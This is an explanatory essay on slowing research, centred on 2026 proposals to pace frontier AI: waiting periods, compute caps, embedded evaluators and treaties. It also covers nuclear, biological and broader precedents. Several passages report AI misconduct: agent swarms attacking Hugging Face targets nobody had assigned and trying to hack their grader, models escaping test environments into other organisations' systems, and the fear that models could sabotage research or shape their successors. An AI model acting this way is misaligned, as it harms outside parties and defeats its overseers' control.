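The 2026 weaknesses seem more like the short-lived kind of secret, since two companies found them separately within a few months. Some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones, according to Geo News, and one source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. If both figures are right, a complete halt would have used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this kind of research. But the 90-day figure is for general ability, and a group with an equally good model might not look in the right place or use enough computing power, although the government's announcement makes them more likely to look.

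### Using the time for repair

People can replace a weak code, so secrecy about its weakness can end safely once few people still use it. Secrecy about fission could only delay other countries, because nobody could change uranium so that it would not split.

Replacing the codes is slow, though. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish doing so in their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, with critical systems done sooner. Most organisations have fewer experts. CyberScoop reports that the US government was due to retire RSA and similar codes formally by 2030, and that a NIST official said staff losses had slowed the agency's work on the transition. NIST now plans an earlier timetable. A hospital that doesn't know which codes are weak has to treat every old one as urgent. Soghoian warns that a rushed change can take important systems down, and that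 people without solid information may spend money on the wrong repairs.

New codes also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later. If a medical record has to stay private for ten years and someone copies it today while it is encrypted with a weak code, an attack on that code has to stay out of reach until 2036, even if the hospital changes its codes next month.

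## Slow one field, as proposed for AI in 2026

Unlike a weak code, an AI system that pursues goals its makers didn't intend has no reliable fix yet. Some people who build AI want to slow the whole field while they look for one.

AI is the central case of a field slowdown because it is itself dangerous and also speeds up research in other fields. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, imagines that AI in 2028 could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who improve batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old pace, those fields would then make each year. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect very capable systems soon but think those systems will take a long time to change the physical world.

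If AI speeds up much of the rest of science, slowing AI slows that research too. The cures and weapons that AI would have helped produce then arrive later, by roughly the length of the delay. Governments and safety researchers have more time to prepare for the weapons, but patients wait longer for the cures.

### From a pause letter to five principles

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, wanted companies to spend the time agreeing on safety rules that outside experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading company stopped, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, that July.

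In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the appeal *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

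Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for companies to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

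His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, since the law makes certain kinds of coordination between competitors difficult.
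3. The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and take seriously how hard it is to verify them.

Parekh (2026) writes in the newsletter post *AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft backed the September essay within hours. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax.

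The White House soon responded with an accord, which executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed that companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team test that monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. None of these measures limits how fast models improve. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

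On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit them to outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also face a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and capability thresholds that a model could not pass without matching gains in safety. Parekh notes that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This partly answers the complaint that Anthropic wants regulation to burden smaller rivals.

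### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying them for safety to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that if a slowdown gave researchers even an extra year or two before AI became critically powerful, they could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants people to use AI.

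This is a good reason to do technical safety research now, but a weaker one for having done nothing in 2023. The pause letter also called for new regulators, audits, and a system to track large concentrations of computing power. None of that required advanced models to experiment on. Three years later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world still lacked the technical and governance tools to slow the field deliberately. In an essay that Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered in June, Amodei himself complained that legislation moves very slowly compared with AI.

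A slowdown could also give people time to take precautions unrelated to AI's own behaviour. The economics writer Noah Smith, introducing Fist's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, gives the example of better security around biology laboratories. If AI is about to make engineered viruses easier to produce, a year's delay would help by letting DNA suppliers finish setting up their screening, even if nobody learned anything new about AI.

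Amodei opposes a full stop, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His critics disagree mainly with his judgement that safe development is possible on this schedule.

### The instruments

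Embedded evaluators make it possible to check other promises, though they don't slow anything down by themselves. Amodei's model is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank alongside its staff. Evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products. The kind of outside auditor that the White House accord recommends might see much less, because the accord, as Mascellino describes it, does not specify access like an employee's.

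Evaluators can only judge what they know how to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, objects that there is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement, loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The framework leaves a government centre to develop those methods later, with the companies it would evaluate.

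Blocking powers would let a government act on what evaluators find. Amodei wants officials to be able to stop a company from releasing a model, and from training or using it internally, through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. A rule about releases alone would miss some of the most worrying cases, such as the four Mascellino mentions in which Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

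In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports giving the government this power but doubts that any procedure can remove the contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is too immature. Lifland still prefers a government that judges badly to companies that judge their own products.

A waiting period works more mechanically. Once a company trained a significantly better model, it could not use that model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Researchers would keep using the previous model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that still lets the new model do safety and security work. This would give evaluators time to detect a deceptive model before it began writing code for its successor.

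Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest a much longer wait of about nine months, both to slow progress and to delay any chance a model might have to sabotage research or shape its successor in its own interest.

They also propose limiting how companies use their computing power. A company might have to use at least 70% of it to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else, including making models more capable. Auditors inside the company would check these shares. To avoid arguments about which research counts as safety, the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then be giving it to its rivals.

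At the extreme, a government could make companies use all their computing power to serve customers, which would temporarily pause training. Lifland and colleagues regard this as a stopgap because it is simple enough to enforce quickly. People could still use existing models, including for medical research.

The most flexible approach is to limit risk itself. Amodei's fifth principle would stop training or deployment at certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Lifland and colleagues consider having independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government set a maximum, such as 1% existential risk a month. Companies could then move quickly when they had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose a safer method even if it were ten times less efficient.

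A risk limit of 1% a month would allow a total risk of about 11% over a year, and several companies at the limit would together produce more. The greater difficulty is that nobody can measure such a risk to within one percentage point. Lifland and colleagues think a well-run system of this kind would be ideal, but that an incompetent or malicious government could easily misuse it. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers caps on research computing for now. Auditors can check these caps by counting chips and hours, though such counts are only a rough guide to danger.

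### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project has used a model of how AI speeds up its own development to estimate the effect of some of these measures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI research will be fully automated in 2027, meaning that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. They moved their forecast earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast.

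In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The table combines their results with Lifland's.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
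| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

Lifland's estimates are medians from wide ranges. Lifland assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, however small, and calls this assumption generous. In practice, a company would have to wait only after a significant advance, so the delay could be shorter. The forecasts also depend on AI continuing to speed up research. If this stalled, the milestones would arrive later with or without a waiting period.

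The delays are short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model that has already passed its waiting period, which is only slightly behind the newest one. The wait matters more once progress is very fast. Suppose the speed of research is proportional to the ability of the model in use. A two-month wait would then lengthen the doubling time of that ability from one year to just over thirteen months, or from one month to two. This is why the later milestones in the table are delayed more than the earlier ones.

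Gould and Bostock point out that these delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. In their results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days when the wait is 14 days long and by 2.1 days when it is 60. At the second rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The required wait may be longer if each added day continues to produce less delay.

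Anthropic has also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that this is "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the AI Futures model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. These judgements are compatible because six weeks could erase much of Anthropic's commercial lead, but its researchers keep working in the meantime, so the run starts with better methods.

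Safety also depends on more than when a capability arrives. Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to protect its models from theft and to improve their alignment, which means making them behave as their developers intend. According to Parekh, the company has moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving over 100 more. If their work succeeds, a model that arrives three days later could be considerably safer. As with Gan's twelve-month pause, the result depends on how productive the safety research is, which nobody has measured.

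### Plans that need other countries

Lifland thinks the risk can become very small only after many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so the slowdown would require an international agreement. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes that governments coordinate internationally before they introduce serious regulation at home. After Amodei's November essay, Lifland recommended that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he thought American companies should resume as slowly as they could without falling behind, while their government tried to slow China down.

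Lifland and colleagues think most of their domestic instruments could be adapted to an international deal. Auditors would then check how companies in each country divided their computing among customers, safety and research, and independent tests would show whether models were improving faster than the deal allowed. Each government would have to trust auditors who worked inside a rival's most valuable companies. An American auditor in a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese auditor in a Californian one, could learn things that the owners wanted to protect. A similar objection helped to defeat inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

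The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a stricter draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 needed. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI.

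The plan for verification relies mostly on hardware. Countries would track advanced AI chips and move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors into registered sites, where inspectors could monitor their use. Chips are easier to monitor than bacteria because very few factories can make the most advanced ones, and thousands of them in one building use a conspicuous amount of electricity.

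Research would be harder for inspectors to detect, because a researcher can develop a better training method with a modest number of chips. Such methods also weaken the limit on operations. If they made training three times as efficient each year, 10^24 operations would achieve in two years what 9 × 10^24 achieve now. The treaty would ban the research partly for this reason, and enforcement would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The proposal acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

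### Rivals who do not slow down

Many opponents of pacing fear that China would take the lead. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the Trump administration's 2025 plan treated AI as a race, mainly with China, that the United States was most likely to win if the government left companies alone. Some supporters of pacing share part of this concern. Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, signed the July letter but commented that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

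The size of the lead limits what one country can do. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies did not slow down at all, a 60-day waiting period would use up about two months of that lead, and an extra two years would be at least twice as long as the lead itself. Measures that fit within the lead are therefore much weaker than most of the critics want, and the stronger ones need either China's agreement or some way to hold it back.

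Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would also slow China. Chinese companies train some of their models on the outputs of American ones, and could steal American methods or the models themselves. Less advanced American models would leave them less to copy or steal. This argument is stronger if China depends heavily on American work, because a Chinese company with good methods of its own and enough chips would continue at close to its old speed.

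Export controls on chips could preserve the American lead while American companies slow down. Amodei supports tighter controls, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But Parekh (2026) writes in a follow-up post that Amodei and Huang have disagreed about China all year. Controls may also make a treaty harder to negotiate, since they are meant to weaken China, whose agreement the treaty would need. There has been a little cooperation, though. In a note to his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

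### The cost of waiting

Others object to slowing AI because people would lose its benefits. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that any deceleration of AI would lead to deaths from disease, accidents and war that AI could have prevented. Amodei also takes this objection seriously. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

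As a rough calculation, if more capable AI would eventually prevent a third of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths, a four-month delay would lead to about 6.7 million more deaths. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.08 percentage points. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10% should therefore accept the delay if it removed even a hundredth of that risk, while someone who puts it at 0.05% should reject the delay even if it removed the risk completely.

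A slowdown would probably do less harm than this, because the proposals restrict building better models but still let people use existing ones. Biologists could keep designing drugs with them. A cap on research computing might even help, since companies would have to make more of their computing available to customers. Clinical trials would also take time, no matter how good the AI that designed the drug was. But a slowdown that began as a few months could last much longer once an agency had the power to extend it, as arguably happened with nuclear regulation.

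Opponents also doubt that companies need the government to slow them down. Trump promised not to "stifle" AI, and Huang said at the accord's signing that safety is how companies earn trust. A company loses customers if its products misbehave, but this incentive is weakest for the worst outcomes, because the public would bear nearly all the loss from a catastrophe while the company would collect much of the profit from being first. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems.

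### Whether pacing is enough

Some critics object that pacing is too weak to matter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little doesn't remove the danger and the driver should stop. He supposes that AI is six generations away from escaping human control, in which case Anthropic's waiting period of 14 days per generation would delay this by 84 days. That is more than twice the delay Gould and Bostock found, because it assumes that nothing advances during the wait.

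According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and he too calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. If he is right, a two-month delay is a large share of the time left. It would still be useless unless researchers could solve the problem in those two months, and Lifland doubts that even a year or two would be enough for them to be confident of making superintelligence safe.

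Häggström also thinks Anthropic should stop whether or not its competitors do. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for everyone but has adopted only 14 for his own company. Häggström argues that people on track to destroy the world must take any chance to delay it, unconditionally. The writer Scott Alexander has argued against this policy of stopping unilaterally and raising awareness, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin have defended it.

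If a leading AI company stopped alone, the direct effect would be small, because a rival three months behind would reach the same point three months later. The case for stopping alone therefore depends on how others would respond. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that gave up its product over safety might persuade governments to act, just as biologists made the warning about mirror life more convincing by abandoning their own work. But the company might also lose its influence and many of its safety researchers to companies that cared less about safety.

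Amodei relies on a milder form of the same mechanism. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is meanwhile helping to drive the race towards superintelligence, and that the safety standard it encourages others to match is still far too low. The 14-day wait will be a useful test of who is right, since rivals can easily copy it. If none of them do, they are unlikely to accept 90 days voluntarily.

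### What had become law

By early December 2026 no American law limited how fast companies could improve their most capable models. The White House accord created no legal duties. In June Trump signed an executive order on reviewing powerful models before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the final text, which followed industry objections, cut the review from 90 days to 30. Amodei wanted the testing to be mandatory. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not restrict which models they train.

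States may continue to act first. Some members of Congress want a federal law that would stop states from making their own AI rules. Amodei wants any federal bill to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they meet that minimum. Calls for restrictions on AI were already growing, and Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027.

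On 8 December a California senator introduced SB 27, the first bill with strong pacing measures. It would cap the share of their computing that the largest developers can use for research, and make them wait before using a new model to automate that research (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). The combination makes sense, because a cap slows research immediately, while a wait has most of its effect later, when AI does nearly all the work. The bill does not yet give the size of the cap or the length of the wait. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of its sponsors, think it could gain a year if everything went very well.

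They also found several ways around it. The limits cover only models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, and a new model below that size can probably beat the older, larger ones that a company would be allowed to use during the wait. Developers could choose how to count their own computing, or let start-ups do the research for them. They would not need independent verification of their figures until October 2028, eighteen months after the limits took effect. The limits would begin on 1 April 2027, and one forecaster at the AI Futures Project sees an even chance that AI will be able to take over all AI research by that May.

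## Slow knowledge as a whole, and count what that takes

SB 27 would cover a few companies in one field, and people have already found ways around it. A general slowdown would have to cover laboratories in every field and country. Tanny's diagnosis suggests such a slowdown, since he blames the growth of knowledge itself.

### What a general slowdown could consist of

Governments could slow the growth of knowledge by spending less on research, which would not require bans or inspections. But companies would still fund research they expected to lead to products. The cuts would fall mainly on research without a likely product, such as astronomy, and that research is rarely the most dangerous. Tanny's proposal to stop funding AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology is much narrower.

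Governments could also require a licence for research. Bostrom suggests licences for people who do biology at home, background checks on staff in some laboratories, and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely watched companies. Licensing every science would require officials who could judge projects in every field, including projects whose results nobody can predict.

Limits on publication would slow researchers who build on each other's findings. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a journal that would check a result, announce that it exists without giving details, and record it so that the author could get credit later. Grace had AI in mind and took the idea from the physicists who held back uranium papers in 1940. If every journal did this, scientists would waste years repeating hidden work, and few people could catch a mistake.

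Limits on computing might come closest to slowing knowledge as a whole, since nearly every science now uses computers. Grace lists restrictions on making and trading chips as one way to slow AI, and other writers want a permanent cap on the computing that goes into any one AI model. But these proposals would slow other sciences only to the extent that those sciences depend on AI.

Research could also slow as a side effect of cultural change. Some economists who oppose endless growth want societies to aim for having enough instead of as much as possible, and to cap the resources they use. Nobody can order a change like this, but it needs little enforcement once it takes hold. Grace points out that hardly anyone wears Victorian clothes in the street, although no law forbids it.

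Almost none of these proposals cover knowledge as a whole. One exception came from Theodore Kaczynski, who wanted people to give up modern technology altogether and killed three people with bombs during a 17-year campaign. He also influenced a much more respectable debate.

### Whole fields or narrow bans

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, was troubled to find some merit in Kaczynski's passage about dependence on machines. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in two ways. Their products might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Misusing the technologies would also require only knowledge, not rare materials or large factories.

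Joy considered alternatives before he proposed giving up any technology or knowledge. He thought defences would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat. For example, tiny machines designed to protect living things from other tiny machines might attack the living things instead. Moving to other planets would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. The only realistic choice he saw was "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

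Joy's main precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Officials had realised that such weapons would be hard to invent but easy for terrorists or hostile states to copy. Joy thought inspectors could verify a wider relinquishment if companies opened their work to them, trade secrets got new protection, and the companies' scientists swore to report violations. The biological weapons treaty is a poor model for verification because it had no inspectors and the Soviet Union broke it for two decades.

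The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed that the dangers were real, but in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) he objected to giving up whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology comes from thousands of separate projects to make things smaller, so there is no single programme to stop. He added that a ban would deprive cancer patients of treatments and drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would do it.

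Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. If they built other self-copying machines, each one would have to get its instructions from a secure central computer, which could withhold them. Similarly, biologists in 2024 warned against mirror bacteria but not against mirror-image drugs.

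His worry about underground research is more convincing for virology than for advanced computer chips, because someone might alter a virus in a small hidden laboratory, but nobody can hide a chip factory. He also accepted that the good and bad parts of technology depend on each other. That is a reason not to ban a whole field, but it also weakens narrow bans, because permitted research in related areas keeps making the banned technology easier to build.

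Kurzweil pointed to computer viruses as evidence that people can manage self-copying dangers. He thought the harm from these viruses was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks, and he expected people to respond far more vigorously to something deadly. But defenders learned to stop computer viruses by studying attacks that everyone had survived. They might not get that chance with a self-copying organism that killed most of the people it reached.

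Even Kurzweil's narrower plan included regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance. The two men therefore disagreed more about how much research to forbid than about whether to monitor researchers.

### Bostrom's four routes to a stable world

Bostrom considers four possible ways to protect a civilisation if some future invention would otherwise destroy it. The first is to restrict technological development. He counts scientific ideas and ways of organising people as technology, so a complete stop would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. He calls this "exceedingly unpromising", though he supports giving up particular lines of research.

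His story about easily made nuclear bombs shows how hard it would be to suppress even one science. If the American government learned the secret first and banned nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, it would have to close university physics departments without explaining why. Some of the students and professors it had thrown out would guess the reason. Others would leak the secret to impress colleagues or protest against the ban, and physicists abroad would discover it themselves.

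The second route is to change what people want. Bostrom doubts that this would do much about weapons that anyone can use. He guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation would cut this risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. Reducing the group from, say, 2,000 to 1,000 would prevent the disaster only if the weapon required between 1,000 and 2,000 people. Changing minds could help more with wars, since a few governments decide whether to fight them. Bostrom notes that an invention that rewards striking first would be much less alarming if the rivals got on as well as Finland and Sweden.

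The third route is preventive policing so effective that states could stop almost anyone who began to prepare an act of mass destruction. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer could question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of the world's output.

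The fourth is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their security is at stake. It could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors to make sure nobody rebuilt them. Some dangers would require both policing and governance. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to watch its citizens, even out of respect for privacy, would endanger all the others.

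Bostrom presents these as conditions for general protection and says openly that he does not weigh everything for and against them. He lists serious drawbacks:

- Surveillance could help dictators put down rebellions and let a majority impose its views on everyone else.
- People who thought somebody was recording them might become timid and conventional.
- A world government could be remote, slow and hard to accept as legitimate.
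- If a harmful ideology captured it, no rival country would be left to show that something else worked better.

Bostrom also mentions benefits, such as less crime and fewer wars. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* criticises Bostrom, and in a discussion of the essay a reader objected that it made him sound like an advocate of surveillance. The author admitted that some of the wording was sloppy but still thought Bostrom's narrower claim was wrong.

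Policing and governance are meant to make continued research safe, so they are alternatives to a general slowdown. But enforcing a worldwide slowdown would require much the same powers. A government that could find and stop any forbidden experiment could ban the few most dangerous ones and allow the rest. It would have a reason to slow all research only if it could not tell which experiments were dangerous.

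Bostrom thinks such a system might take years to build, while a new danger could leave only days to respond. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He accepts that even this would make oppression more likely, since a later government could switch the system on for its own purposes.

### The risk of a world government

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, warns people who want countries to unite against threats to humanity that "unification itself is the greater threat". In his chapter of a 2008 book on global catastrophes, which he quoted on the economics website Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more.

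Caplan starts from the fact that the worst totalitarian states did not last. Hitler lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. He explained on Econlib (2005) that a regime can last only if its future leaders still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, the regime has to let those leaders learn from abroad or fall dangerously behind, and what they learn can weaken their faith. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could shut out such influences completely.

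A reader replied that a world government would also lack the foreign enemy that dictators use as an excuse for taking more power. Another answered that politicians already ignore constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on a web forum, to last, a totalitarian regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself, which involves several unlikely steps.

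Caplan's 5% averages only about 0.005% a year, but it applies to the world as he expects it to develop. The yearly risk would presumably be higher if a world government already existed. Suppose such a government removed a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction but had a 0.02% yearly chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. Humanity would then have an 82% chance of avoiding both for a thousand years, compared with 37% without the government. If the yearly chance of tyranny were also 0.1%, the government would not improve those odds. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either yearly risk. Caplan wrote that anyone who feared for the future after reading his chapter was taking him too seriously.

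### Falling behind

Without a world government, countries would have to slow down by agreement, and each would be tempted to keep going while the others slowed. Kurzweil wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for a company or a nation. The temptation is stronger with a general slowdown than with a narrow ban, because a country that complied would risk falling behind in medicine, industry and weapons at once.

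If careful countries slow their research while others don't, they can also make it more likely that a careless country makes a dangerous discovery first. Suppose careful and careless countries each do half the world's research, and together they would make such a discovery in 30 years. If the careful countries halve their research, the world's total falls by a quarter and the discovery takes 40 years. But the careful countries now do only a third of the research, so the chance that a careless country gets there first rises from 50% to 67%, and the careful countries lose some influence over what happens next.

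Slowing research works better if the careless countries mostly copy. American officials reasoned this way when they gave up biological weapons, because they expected others to benefit from American inventions. Copying also means that a country loses less by slowing its own research, since it can still read what the rest of the world publishes.

The unilateralist's curse can lead to harm even when all the researchers mean well. Suppose an experiment is too dangerous to do, and each of 20 laboratories has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. At least one will go ahead 64% of the time, or 92% of the time with 50 laboratories. If the 20 laboratories agreed to follow a majority vote, the chance would be almost zero, provided that they did not all make the same mistake. Joint decisions can therefore prevent much harm without policing, though they don't stop someone who ignores the vote.

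### What restraint has cost

Germany's nuclear phase-out has given economists unusually good data on the downsides of caution. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany quickly shut several reactors, and it closed the last ones in 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) used hourly power plant records and machine learning to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. *The Unintended Consequences* (Winters) gives a comparison for 2017.

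| Germany in 2017 | With the phase-out | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, billion kilowatt-hours | 86 | 139 |
| Coal | 279 | 244 |
| Gas | 40 | 32 |
| Net exports of electricity | 17 | 27 |
| Renewables and other sources | 176 | 176 |
| Deaths from air pollution | 8,550 | 7,407 |

The difference is about 1,140 deaths a year, close to the 1,100 in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The 2019 paper put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from these deaths. In the 2022 journal version, Jarvis and colleagues estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion. They still concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the policy worthwhile.

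The comparison assumes that Germany would have had the same amount of renewable power with or without the reactor closures. If the closures led Germans to build wind and solar farms they would not otherwise have built, the true death toll was lower. For example, if those farms replaced half of the lost nuclear power, the estimated toll would fall by roughly half.

Other estimates differ widely, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, in *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, also used hourly data and found that Germany could have avoided a total of 5,800 deaths. WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, puts the figure at 24,000 in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026). An earlier edition gave 19,200 and assumed that coal replaced 98% of the lost electricity. In the comparison for 2017, coal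 made up only about 65% of the difference, and lower exports and more gas made up most of the rest.

Golden rice is a harder case. In 2000, scientists announced that they had altered rice so that the grain contained beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of this vitamin blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The Philippines approved the rice for farmers in 2021, but a court there withdrew the permit in 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay had caused the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade, equivalent to 23,000 children each losing 60 years.

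The estimate assumes the rice was ready from the start, which critics dispute. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and some later ones gave poor harvests in field trials. The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that these problems had delayed the rice more than its opponents had. If they are right, only part of the loss resulted from restraint.

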